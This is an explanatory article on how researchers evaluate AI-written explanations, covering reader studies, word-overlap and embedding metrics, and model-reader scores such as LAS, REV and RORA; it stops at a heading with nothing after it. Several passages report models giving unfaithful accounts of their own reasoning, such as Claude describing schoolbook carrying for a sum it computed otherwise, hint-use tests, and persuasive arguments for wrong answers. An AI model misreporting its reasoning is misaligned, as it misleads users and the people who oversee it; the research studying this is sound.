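# Judging machine-written explanations: automatic metrics, task outcomes and the measurement of persuasiveness

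## What a machine-written explanation is and what can be measured about it

A machine-written explanation, which some papers call a rationale, is a text that an AI system produces to support an answer, a prediction or a recommendation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce these explanations by default, usually adding a few sentences of supporting detail to a factual answer and a worked derivation to a mathematical one. The methods for judging explanations come mostly from two research fields. Methods for scoring the writing come from natural language generation, the study of programs that write text. Explainable AI, which tries to make machine-learning systems understandable to people, contributed tests of whether an explanation matches what the system did and whether anyone can use it.

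In explainable AI, "explanation" often implies an account of the system's own workings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in its everyday sense, for the details that support an answer, whether or not they reflect how the model reached it. This sense fits what chatbots produce.

In their experiment, 308 American adults read factual questions, each with a response from an AI system, and gave their own final answers. One question was whether all people are born with fingerprints. Some participants saw the answer "no" with a paragraph about adermatoglyphia, a rare genetic disorder that leaves the fingertips smooth. Others saw "yes" with a paragraph on how fingerprints form between the 10th and 16th weeks of gestation and differ even between identical twins. The correct answer is no. The paragraph for "yes" reads well and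 much of it is true, but none of it addresses whether some people are born without fingerprints. ChatGPT wrote both paragraphs because the researchers asked it to justify each answer.

The reader, meaning the person who uses the explanation to make a decision, must now accept or reject the answer. Across all the questions, participants rated how well a response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. Responses with an explanation and no source links averaged 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so the ratings did not distinguish between them. Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and of wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Wrong answers started higher because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The explanations helped somewhat, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

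### Five properties under one word

People who call an explanation good may have any of five properties in mind.

Text quality covers fluency, grammar, coherence and similarity to what a competent person would have written. A text can score poorly on these measures and still serve its reader. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, ChatGPT was asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It wrote a defence of "yes" that put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at around 430 million, which is just under half. Three of the twelve wrong-answer explanations contradicted themselves in this way. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the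 gap. Even so, a metric that rewards coherence would have given higher scores to the explanations that misled more people.

Plausibility is how sensible an explanation seems to a person, so it depends on the person. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical text whose technical vocabulary convinces a layperson, while a doctor spots the faulty reasoning. They would rather judge explanations by the actions they support.

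Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers traced the internal computation of its model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That description is fluent, sensible and correct as arithmetic, but it is a false report of what the model had done.

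Some explanations are also faithful but unconvincing. In another experiment, Anthropic added hints, some of them deliberately wrong, to exam-style questions and checked whether the model admitted using them. A model that replies, in effect, "I chose A because a note told me to" is explaining its choice faithfully, but the note is a very poor reason to believe A.

Researchers can seldom trace a computation as they did with the sum. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the general point that faithfulness is not directly observable, which leaves only indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. A model answers a question and explains itself. A second model then guesses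 how the first will answer a slightly altered question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained information about the models' behaviour. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five guessing models to the wrong prediction. In one case GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which a reader who found the principle reasonable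 would have had no reason to expect.

Perceived persuasiveness is how persuasive people say a text is, while actual persuasiveness is how much the text changes what people believe, choose or do, compared with not seeing it. The literature uses these terms carelessly. For example, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a long survey, lists plausibility as "also known as persuasiveness". *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that shows why the terms should be kept separate. Four people first compared arguments from four language models and picked the most believable, and GPT-4o won. GPT-4o then argued for right and wrong answers to common-sense questions, and people rated how likely each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by 0.47 and 0.45 points on two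 sets of questions, but arguments for right answers lowered theirs by 0.26 and 0.44.

People had found GPT-4o's arguments the most believable, but the model could still move them in the wrong direction. One right answer was that a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private in the bedroom, and GPT-4o argued for it sensibly. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt that it is obvious. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with other participants, so the exact sizes of the changes call for some caution.

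Usefulness is how much an explanation improves performance on a stated task. Persuading the reader helps only when the answer is right. In an early experiment on checking factual claims, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found that people judged 74% of claims correctly with a ChatGPT explanation and 59% with no help. People with explanations scored 87% when the explanation reached the right verdict and 35% when it reached the wrong one, compared with 49% for unaided people on the same wrongly explained claims. Readers saw the AI's verdict and reasons together, so these figures don't measure how much the reasons added.

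Explanations can also be both persuasive and useful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. People who saw the AI's prediction with an explanation were 72.5% accurate, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the prediction and 60% for the AI alone. People given explanations had the highest rates of accepting right predictions (89.2%) and recovering from wrong ones (47.5%). The explanations also received the highest ratings for clarity and trust, so ratings and results agreed in this case. This is likely because an LSAT question, unlike the fingerprint question, contains most of what a reader needs to check the argument.

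### Measures of the text and measures of its effect

Researchers on text generation have long separated intrinsic evaluation, which tests a system's output in itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which tests whether the output achieves its purpose. Gatt and Krahmer (2018), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary program that writes weather reports for an offshore oil rig. An intrinsic evaluation would test whether a report is readable and matches the forecast data, while an extrinsic evaluation would test whether it helps the engineers plan their drilling and maintenance better.

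Both people and programs can measure a text rather than its effects. A person does this by rating a report for fluency, and a program does it by counting the words the report shares with a human-written one. Actual persuasiveness and usefulness are effects, and measuring them requires a comparison with readers who did not see the text. Plausibility and perceived persuasiveness are harder to classify, because they are readers' opinions of a text but look like evidence of its effect on them. Faithfulness concerns the relation between the text and the model, so it cannot be established by asking readers.

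Measuring effects is expensive and sometimes impossible. Gatt and Krahmer describe a family of programs that summarised the records of newborn babies in intensive care. Researchers tested an early version away from the ward by having doctors and nurses choose treatments based on the summaries, then comparing their choices with those of senior specialists. A later version ran on the ward with live data. Ethical considerations ruled out an experiment on treatment decisions there, so the researchers had to use a weaker measure, asking nurses how understandable, accurate and helpful the summaries were.

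### Three levels of evaluation

Tests of explanations also differ in how close they come to real use. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the standard classification, which has three levels. The paper was written before chatbots were common and covers all kinds of interpretable systems, but its levels also apply to written explanations.

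- **Real users on the real task** (application-grounded evaluation). Doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, or pupils use a program's homework hints and then sit a test. The baseline to beat is the help that a human-written explanation would give.
- **People on a simplified task** (human-grounded evaluation). Laypeople choose the better of two explanations, predict the system's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change for the output to change.
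- **No people at all** (functionally-grounded evaluation). A formal property, such as how few variables a model uses, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

A study needs to be placed on both scales. The fingerprint experiment belongs to the middle level because it used paid online participants and trivia questions, yet it measured an effect. Asking practising doctors which of two explanations they prefer would involve the right people but measure only their opinion.

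Doshi-Velez and Kim thought evaluation without people was most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy used in their place. They left open which proxies suit which real tasks, and proposed to find out by filling in a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. They acknowledged that each cell would be expensive to fill.

### What a correlation says about a metric

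Researchers usually validate an automatic metric, a score that a program computes without human raters, by correlating it with human ratings. A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to +1. At +1 the two sets of numbers rise together in perfect step, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in perfect step as the other rises. Values in between make a metric look better than it is, because the share of variation that a straight-line relation accounts for is the square of the ordinary coefficient. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves three quarters of the variation unaccounted for.

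A correlation coefficient also depends on what people rated. Gatt and Krahmer cite a 2009 study of computer-written weather forecasts by Ehud Reiter and Anja Belz. Correlations between metrics and human judgements ranged from 0.3 to 0.87, depending on the version of the metric and on whether the comparison included human-written texts. The metrics correlated far better with ratings of clarity than with ratings of accuracy. This is a problem when an explanation supports a wrong answer, because it could score well for being clear despite being inaccurate.

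A metric can be used to compare systems or to compare individual texts, and it may do well at one and badly at the other. Suppose system A writes three explanations that a metric scores 70, 60 and 50, and people rate them 3, 4 and 5. System B's three score 40, 30 and 20, and people rate them 1, 2 and 3. A has the higher average on both measures, so the metric identifies the better system. Within each system, however, it ranks the explanations in reverse order. Pooling all six gives a positive correlation of about 0.4, which comes entirely from the gap between the systems. Averages over hundreds of texts can hide the same reversal, and they also cancel out random errors that matter a good deal for any one text.

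Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, notes that machine-translation researchers commonly found good agreement between metrics and human ratings for whole systems but much less for single sentences, and that work on text generation often mixed the two kinds of result. She compared nine systems on 223 inputs at both levels. Across the nine system averages, the only statistically significant correlation was between METEOR, a measure of word overlap that allows for synonyms, and ratings of whether the text conveyed the right content. Across single texts, every pairing of a metric with a human rating was significant, with coefficients of 0.73 for that same pair and 0.49 to 0.59 for the rest. These significance results partly reflect sample size, since nine averages are too few to establish much and even a modest correlation is significant across two thousand texts. A developer can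 use system averages to choose between two models, but a reader deciding whether to believe a particular explanation needs a measure that works on single texts.

Nobody in these comparisons had to make a decision. The metrics predicted ratings with varying success, and the fingerprint experiment shows that a rating may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Developers can compute thousands of scores but run only a few experiments with readers, so they need to know when a score on the text predicts how the text will affect a decision.

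## Comparing an explanation with a human-written reference

The easiest automatic check compares an explanation with a reference explanation, which a person wrote to justify the right answer. It needs a dataset that gives the right answer and a reference explanation for each question. In e-SNLI, a widely used example, a system takes two sentences, such as one about a man playing the accordion on a sidewalk and one about a man performing a mime act there. It labels the first as implying the second, contradicting it or doing neither, and generates an explanation for the label. A program then compares that explanation with the reference and returns a number.

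Comparing an explanation with a human-written reference only makes sense if similarity to the reference indicates quality, and some researchers state that assumption openly. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) assumes that an explanation is more likely to be good if it shares more words with the reference. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) uses similarity as a sign of how plausible an explanation would seem to users. Others have tested the assumption by collecting human ratings, with mostly discouraging results.

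### How the scores work

BLEU, which dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation, counts the word sequences that two texts share:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the explanation's single words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four. A word counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system cannot raise its score by repeating "the". The brevity penalty stops a system from scoring well with only one or two words that are likely to be in the reference. It equals 1 when the explanation is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the explanation.

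ROUGE, a family of measures from summarisation research, originally works in the opposite direction, measuring how much of the reference appears in the generated text. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. METEOR, which also comes from machine translation, matches the words of the two texts and accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word, so that "smiling" can match "smile".

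An example from *e-ViL* (2021), a benchmark for explanations of answers about images, shows how counting shared words can go wrong. Asked whether a girl in a picture is happy, a system answers yes. One correct explanation could be "because she has a big smile on her face". If the picture shows a match, another could be "because her team just scored a goal". Suppose the first is the reference and one system writes the second. Another system copies the reference but replaces "smile" with "frown", so its explanation is false and supports the opposite answer. The false explanation would still score higher because it shares more words with the reference.

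| Score | "…her team just scored a goal" (correct) | "…she has a big frown on her face" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words, p₁ | 3/7 | 8/9 |
| Two-word sequences, p₂ | 0/6 | 6/8 |
| Three-word sequences, p₃ | 0/5 | 4/7 |
| Four-word sequences, p₄ | 0/4 | 2/6 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.60 |
| Share of reference words found (ROUGE-1) | 3/9 | 8/9 |

The correct explanation gets zero because BLEU multiplies the four shares together. Programs that score single sentences often replace the zeros with small positive numbers, but the score stays close to zero. METEOR's synonym matching doesn't help either, because scoring a goal is a different reason for being happy, not a synonym for "smile".

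Embedding metrics try to compare meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, arranged so that texts used in similar ways get similar lists. BERTScore takes its embeddings from BERT, an early language model from Google, which gives each word a list that depends on the words around it. The program measures the similarity of every word in the explanation to every word in the reference, using the cosine of the angle between their lists, and keeps the best match for each:

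precision P = average, over the explanation's words, of the best match in the reference

recall R = average, over the reference's words, of the best match in the explanation

BERTScore = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

This handles paraphrase much better than BLEU, because "grin" can get most of the credit for matching "smile". But the sentence with "frown" still scores high. Suppose the eight words it shares with the reference each score 1 and "frown" scores 0.5 against its best match. Precision is then 8.5/9, or 0.94. The sentence about the goal could reach 0.94 only if nearly all its words had close counterparts in the reference. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of how researchers have validated such metrics, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn that sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings.

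BLEURT uses a neural network, rather than a fixed formula, to predict the score a person would give a generated text, given a reference. Its developers trained the network on artificially altered sentences and on human ratings. The scores have no natural zero and are often negative, so they are useful only for comparisons.

### Tests against human ratings

*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) reports one of the first tests specific to explanations. The researchers collected explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain events affect one another's probability, and had people rate them for clarity and informativeness. BERTScore and BLEURT agreed with the ratings better than BLEU and ROUGE did, but the agreement was still modest. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel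 and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of 11 metrics reached an average Spearman (rank-based) correlation of 0.39, while the clarity and informativeness ratings correlated with each other at 0.82.

*e-ViL* ran a much larger test, with four models and three datasets. For each combination, the researchers sampled 300 explanations and showed each one to three people. Each rater first answered the question about the image, then judged whether the explanation justified the answer, choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", scored as 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. The researchers discarded the ratings of anyone who answered the question wrong, which left human scores for 3,566 explanations. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each metric with those scores.

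| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X (simple questions about photos) | e-SNLI-VE (whether a sentence is true of a photo) | VCR (film stills that call for guesses about people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |

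The highest overall correlation, 0.293, means that ranking explanations by BERTScore accounts for about 9% of the variation in how people ranked them. Even this may overstate the agreement. BERTScore's correlations on the three datasets average only 0.25, and the pooled figure is probably higher because explanations in the easiest dataset tend to score well with both BERTScore and people. On the film stills, BLEU and ROUGE had no statistically significant relation to human judgement.

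These correlations are for single texts, and a metric that fails there could still rank whole systems correctly. Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this possibility on e-SNLI in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*. They showed crowd workers explanations from models whose BLEU scores ran from about 19 to 29 on a scale of 100, with BLEURT scores between −0.82 and −0.51. A gain of ten BLEU points would normally count as a large improvement in this field, but the workers' ratings of the explanations' correctness, grammar and use of common sense did not reflect it.

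In a 2022 experiment, Schuff and colleagues examined the public leaderboard for HotpotQA, where research teams had been competing for years. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. A system answers each question and selects the sentences that support its answer, which serve as the explanation. The main score, joint-F1, combines the answer's overlap with the correct answer and the selected sentences' overlap with those marked by human annotators. The study bears on BLEU and BERTScore only by analogy, because these systems select text rather than write it, but all three metrics score an explanation against a human reference.

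The researchers took ten real systems from the leaderboard and built five artificial ones, including one that always gave the right answer with exactly the annotated sentences. Seventy-five crowd workers, five per system, each judged 25 questions, rating whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached it. They then filled in a questionnaire on the system's usability. Most Kendall correlations between automatic scores and human ratings were below 0.5. A Kendall correlation is the share of system pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

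The real system with the highest joint-F1 also came first for usability. But the artificial system with a perfect joint-F1 of 1.00 got a usability rating of 83.3 out of 100, below seven of the ten real systems. Another artificial system gave right answers and presented the entire set of articles, about 41 sentences on average, as its explanation. Its joint-F1 was 0.12 and its usability rating was 85.8. With five raters per system, the 2.5-point gap between these two systems means little, but the raters clearly didn't think the longer explanation was as bad as its joint-F1 implies.

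The correlation between joint-F1 and human ratings also fell over time, from moderate to low, and was negative in some periods. The researchers compared systems submitted within the same 12 months and moved that window forward through about three years of submissions. They attribute the decline to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people start aiming for it. Teams compete on joint-F1, and some of their gains come from matching the annotators' habits, which does not help readers.

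Another possible explanation is that later systems tend to have similar scores near the top of the leaderboard. A correlation shrinks when the things being compared hardly differ, even if nobody has gamed the metric. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2020 study of machine translation in which metrics' correlations with human judgement weakened among the best systems and among systems of similar quality. Ten systems spread over three years are too few to separate the two causes. Either one makes the metric less useful to a developer, who is usually choosing between good systems with similar scores.

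Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give more direct evidence that explanation scores can be gamed. They studied explanations that highlight the important words in a text, using scores that need no human reference. They raised a model's scores dramatically without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test data.

### Why the correlations vary so much

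A recent study from the insurance industry got much better results. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on about two million vehicle warranty claims. The model reads a customer's complaint and a mechanic's diagnosis and writes the repair that should follow, such as "replace tire". People scored its output from 0 to 1, and the researchers compared nine automatic scores with these ratings. The best Spearman correlation, 0.73, came from a metric that compares single embeddings of each whole text. A language-model grader, a chatbot prompted to do the scoring, reached 0.72, followed by BLEURT at 0.70, BERTScore at 0.68 and BLEU at 0.58.

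BLEU's correlation here is about twice the highest that any metric reached across the *e-ViL* datasets, and the difference has a lot to do with the tasks. A worn part usually calls for one repair, which mechanics describe in a few standard words. An explanation can cite any of several reasons, and a single reference covers only one of them. *e-ViL* suggests this as the cause of its own results, since its film stills invite speculation and so allow more ways to explain the same answer. Collecting several references per question would help, but it would require more work from human writers.

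The insurance raters also had a different task from the *e-ViL* raters. They scored how closely the output matched the reference in meaning, which is what the metrics are meant to measure. The *e-ViL* raters judged whether an explanation justified the answer, which many texts unlike the reference do. The 0.73 is therefore good evidence that an embedding can substitute for a person comparing two texts. It is much weaker evidence about explanations, because the model in that study was not writing them.

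Even among ratings of explanations, how well a metric agrees with people depends on what they are asked. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) reports that BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with people's votes on grammar but clearly disagreed with their votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which deals with explanations of why a post is hateful, BLEURT correlated at 0.50 with ratings of informativeness and 0.41 with ratings of clarity. Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Oliva and colleagues point out that in Reiter and Belz's weather-forecast study, most metrics agreed better with non-experts than with experts.

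References can also be bad. *e-ViL* reports that human raters gave a "no" or "weak no" to 9% of the human-written explanations in VQA-X, 12% in VCR and 17% in e-SNLI-VE. For the accordion player, the e-SNLI reference says that the man is "either playing the accordion or performs a mime act" and then rambles about happy people passing by and angry people glaring. The highest-scoring model in the 2021 experiment by Schuff and colleagues wrote that he cannot be doing both at the same time, which is the actual reason. A weaker model wrote "the man is either playing the accordion or a mime". On BLEU's single-word measure, the weaker model scores 9/10 and the better one 8/16, because the weaker model reproduced the reference's mistake.

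The insurance data has the same problem. Mo and colleagues inspected 81 outputs that their language-model grader had marked low and found that 19 meant the same as the reference. One mechanic had written that he would "remove and replace tire due to impact to the tire", with further remarks about driving on it while flat, and the model wrote "replace tire". In six other cases the model named the right part but the wrong repair, for example "replace timing cover" when the reference was "reseal timing cover", a one-word difference between repairs that cost very different amounts.

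### What the metrics are good for

The case for these metrics is mostly practical. Once the references exist, scoring another thousand explanations costs almost nothing, so developers can do it after every change to a model. *e-ViL* used automatic metrics to choose its models' training settings, even though it had shown how weak the correlations were, because paying people to rate every variant would have been too expensive.

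The scores are also repeatable. A new group of raters would give somewhat different answers, but the same text and reference give the same BLEU score each time, as long as the software stays the same. One model's e-SNLI explanations scored 33.7 in its developers' paper and 29.0 when Schuff and colleagues recalculated BLEU with their own setup, a gap as large as many published improvements.

Easily computed, repeatable scores are good for catching regressions, where an update breaks something that used to work. If a new version cuts its explanations off halfway or starts describing the wrong image, its average score will probably drop and the developer can investigate. Oliva and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which word-overlap metrics were reasonably good at spotting poor systems but struggled to separate medium from good ones. They recommend choosing metrics to suit the task, with word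 overlap for short factual texts and embeddings where paraphrase is likely.

None of this justifies using the metrics to decide which of two good systems explains better. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which replaced *e-ViL*'s human raters with METEOR and BERTScore, sensibly draws no conclusions from small differences between models. Mo and colleagues are less cautious. They scored several commercial models on their repair task by embedding similarity alone. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.72, behind the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini at 0.79 and their own model at 0.87, and they concluded that training on insurance data matters more than scale. That may well be true of their own model, which also did better than three alternatives when people did the scoring. But no human ratings support ranking GPT-5.2 below GPT-4o-mini, and a model that described repairs in different words from the mechanics would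 lose points even if the repairs were right.

A larger gap is that *e-ViL* sampled only explanations of answers that the model had got right, and assumed for simplicity that an explanation of a wrong answer is always false. Its correlations therefore can't show how a metric would score something like the fluent paragraph claiming that everyone is born with fingerprints. A metric might well give that paragraph a low score, since a reference for the right answer would mention the rare disorder and the paragraph does not. That would be an advantage over the readers' ratings in the fingerprint experiment, which were the same for right and wrong answers. But a developer who has the reference also has the right answer, and can mark the system's answer wrong without reading the explanation.

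The validation studies also compared metric scores only with ratings and did not test whether the scores predicted better decisions. A chatbot user can't use the metric to judge an explanation unless someone has already written the answer to the question and the reasons for it.

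## Testing whether an explanation helps a model find the answer

Researchers can judge an explanation without a reference explanation by measuring whether it helps a reader reach an answer. The least expensive reader is another language model, called a model reader. It answers the same question with and without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy is the explanation's score.

These metrics developed from simulatability, the degree to which an observer can predict a system's output. The observer was originally a person. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to explanations written in ordinary language and used a model as the observer.

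In some of these tests the model reader has to predict the system's answer, right or wrong, while in others, such as a variant by Sarah Wiegreffe, Ana Marasović and Noah Smith, it has to find the right answer. The choice makes no difference when the system is right, but it can reverse the score when the system is wrong. The paragraph on how fingerprints form before birth would help a model reader predict that the system had answered "yes", so it would score well on the first kind of test. If it also led the model reader away from the right answer, "no", it would get a negative score on the second.

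### Explanations that give the answer away

Suppose a model is asked whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A reasonable explanation is that he is a person and people can ride horses. The text "The answer is True" would help the model at least as much without explaining anything. Researchers call this label leakage, where a "label" is an answer chosen from a fixed list.

Leakage is hard to avoid because good reasons for an answer tend to point to it. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations leak the answer about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% in CoS-E, a collection of explanations for multiple-choice common-sense questions. They wanted to stop leakage from dominating the score, though they did not consider it a fault in itself.

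Their model reader was T5, a small language model from Google, which they trained to predict the system's answers. It makes three predictions for each explanation: from the question alone, from the explanation alone and from both. If it gets the system's answer from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) then gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

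gain = accuracy with question and explanation − accuracy with question alone

LAS = ½ × (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the model reader is right 60 times from the question alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 30/90, or 0.33. On the other ten, it is right six times without the explanation and five times with it, a gain of −0.10. The unadjusted gain over all 100 is 0.29, but LAS is the average of the two groups' gains, (0.33 − 0.10)/2, or about 0.12.

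The adjustment can reverse the verdict. With one system's e-SNLI explanations, the model reader predicted 93.7% of the system's answers, but their LAS was −15.8 percentage points because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the reader. Human-written explanations scored 4.3 points on e-SNLI and 14.7 on the common-sense questions, though some were very poor. One question asked when people buy more products, and the explanation for "economic boom" was "being able to use", which was one of the wrong options and turned the model reader's correct prediction into a wrong one.

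Two weaknesses follow from the LAS formula. A handful of non-leaking explanations can decide the result, as the ten do in the example. The leakage test is crude, since a model reader that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will be right half the time, and each right guess counts as leakage.

### Scoring the information an explanation adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, object that accuracy cannot distinguish a real reason from a restatement. Asked where to keep mushrooms fresh, a system might answer "refrigerator" and explain that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. Chen and colleagues call such a text vacuous and use it as the baseline. They train one model to predict the answer from the vacuous text alone, and another to predict it from the vacuous text plus the explanation. The score compares the probabilities that the two models give to the answer:

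REV = log P(answer | explanation and vacuous text) − log P(answer | vacuous text)

If the probability is 0.60 with the vacuous text and adding the explanation that cold slows spoilage raises it to 0.90, REV is log(0.90/0.60), or 0.41 with natural logarithms. An explanation that leaves the probability at 0.60 scores zero, and one that lowers it to 0.30 scores −0.69, a sign that it does not support the answer.

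On common-sense questions, LAS gave vacuous texts quite high scores, while REV gave them low ones, as intended. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters did. However, a positive score only means that an explanation supports its answer with new information, and the answer may be wrong. Chen and colleagues applied REV to the reasoning that two large models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote before answering. The average scores were similar, at 0.92 for GPT-3 and 0.99 for LaMDA, although GPT-3 got 77% of the questions right and LaMDA only 59%. Within each model, explanations of right and wrong answers also had similar scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend reporting REV alongside accuracy.

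REV also has a problem with yes-or-no questions. "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already settles the answer, so a proper explanation has nothing left to add. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tries to remove the leak from the explanation instead. The researchers train a small model to predict answers from explanations alone and find the words it relied on. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. For example, "The answer is True" may become "The answer is False" in a copy whose correct answer is still "true". The researchers then train the model reader on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything whose link to the answer changes between them. The RORA score is the average log probability this reader gives the right answer, minus the average for a model that sees only the question.

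The comparison of metrics used StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge. The metrics have different scales, so only values in the same row can be compared.

| Metric | Human-written facts | Same facts plus the answer | Vacuous restatement | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
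| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks both sets of facts above both empty texts. LAS is undefined where every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group then has nothing to average.

RORA's scores for single explanations correlated with human judgements at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. This is a clear improvement but leaves most of the variation in the judgements unexplained. Raters were also told to judge only how much the explanation supported the answer, even if they knew the answer was wrong. The agreement is therefore about informativeness, and Jiang and colleagues say that RORA does not check facts.

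### FRAME's axioms and the model reader's own knowledge

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, step back from individual metrics and propose three axioms that any metric of this kind should satisfy:

- The system's own answer, used as if it were an explanation, should get the highest score.
- Rewording a text without changing its meaning should leave the score alone, and changing the meaning should move it.
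- The score should not depend on how good the system is at its task.

They tested three accuracy-based metrics on e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, and none satisfied all three axioms. They also tested a metric of their own, which did best on the highest-score and task-performance axioms. On the remaining axiom, sensitivity to meaning, it came first on e-SNLI but well behind one of the other metrics on both versions of CoS-E.

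The new metric uses a model reader that was not pretrained on general text, because Chan and colleagues argue that a pretrained reader has already learned too much. On e-SNLI, giving the reader the system's answer raised its accuracy by 55 percentage points without pretraining, but by only 9 with it. They also tried to keep people from relying on prior knowledge by shifting every letter of the questions one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". The five annotators had to learn the patterns from examples, and seeing the system's answer then helped them more than it did in plain English.

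FRAME's highest-score axiom puts the bare answer at the top of the ranking, whereas Jiang and colleagues want it near the bottom. The axiom makes sense for checking whether an explanation is consistent with its answer, because the answer is fully consistent with itself. It makes little sense for judging explanations, and Chan and colleagues concede that a bare answer reveals very little about reasoning. They conclude that researchers should move beyond this kind of metric.

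Knowledgeable model readers remain a problem. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had several recent models study examples of a text classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predict its decisions on new texts. The classifier was wrong about half of the new texts, so a model that always gave the right category would score 50%. But a model that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, so it must have made at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes itself. Adding explanations changed the predictions little, except where the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

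One remedy is to hide the category names behind labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested this with a dummy explanation that revealed only which name belonged to which label, for example that Class_0 meant "surgeon". The dummy beat every real explanation method in the comparison. They recommend including such a dummy as a control, using unfamiliar or difficult tasks, and oversampling the system's errors. The models given the explanations had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently. But larger models can also answer more questions without help, so explanations could improve their answers even less.

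### Explanations that argue for the wrong answer

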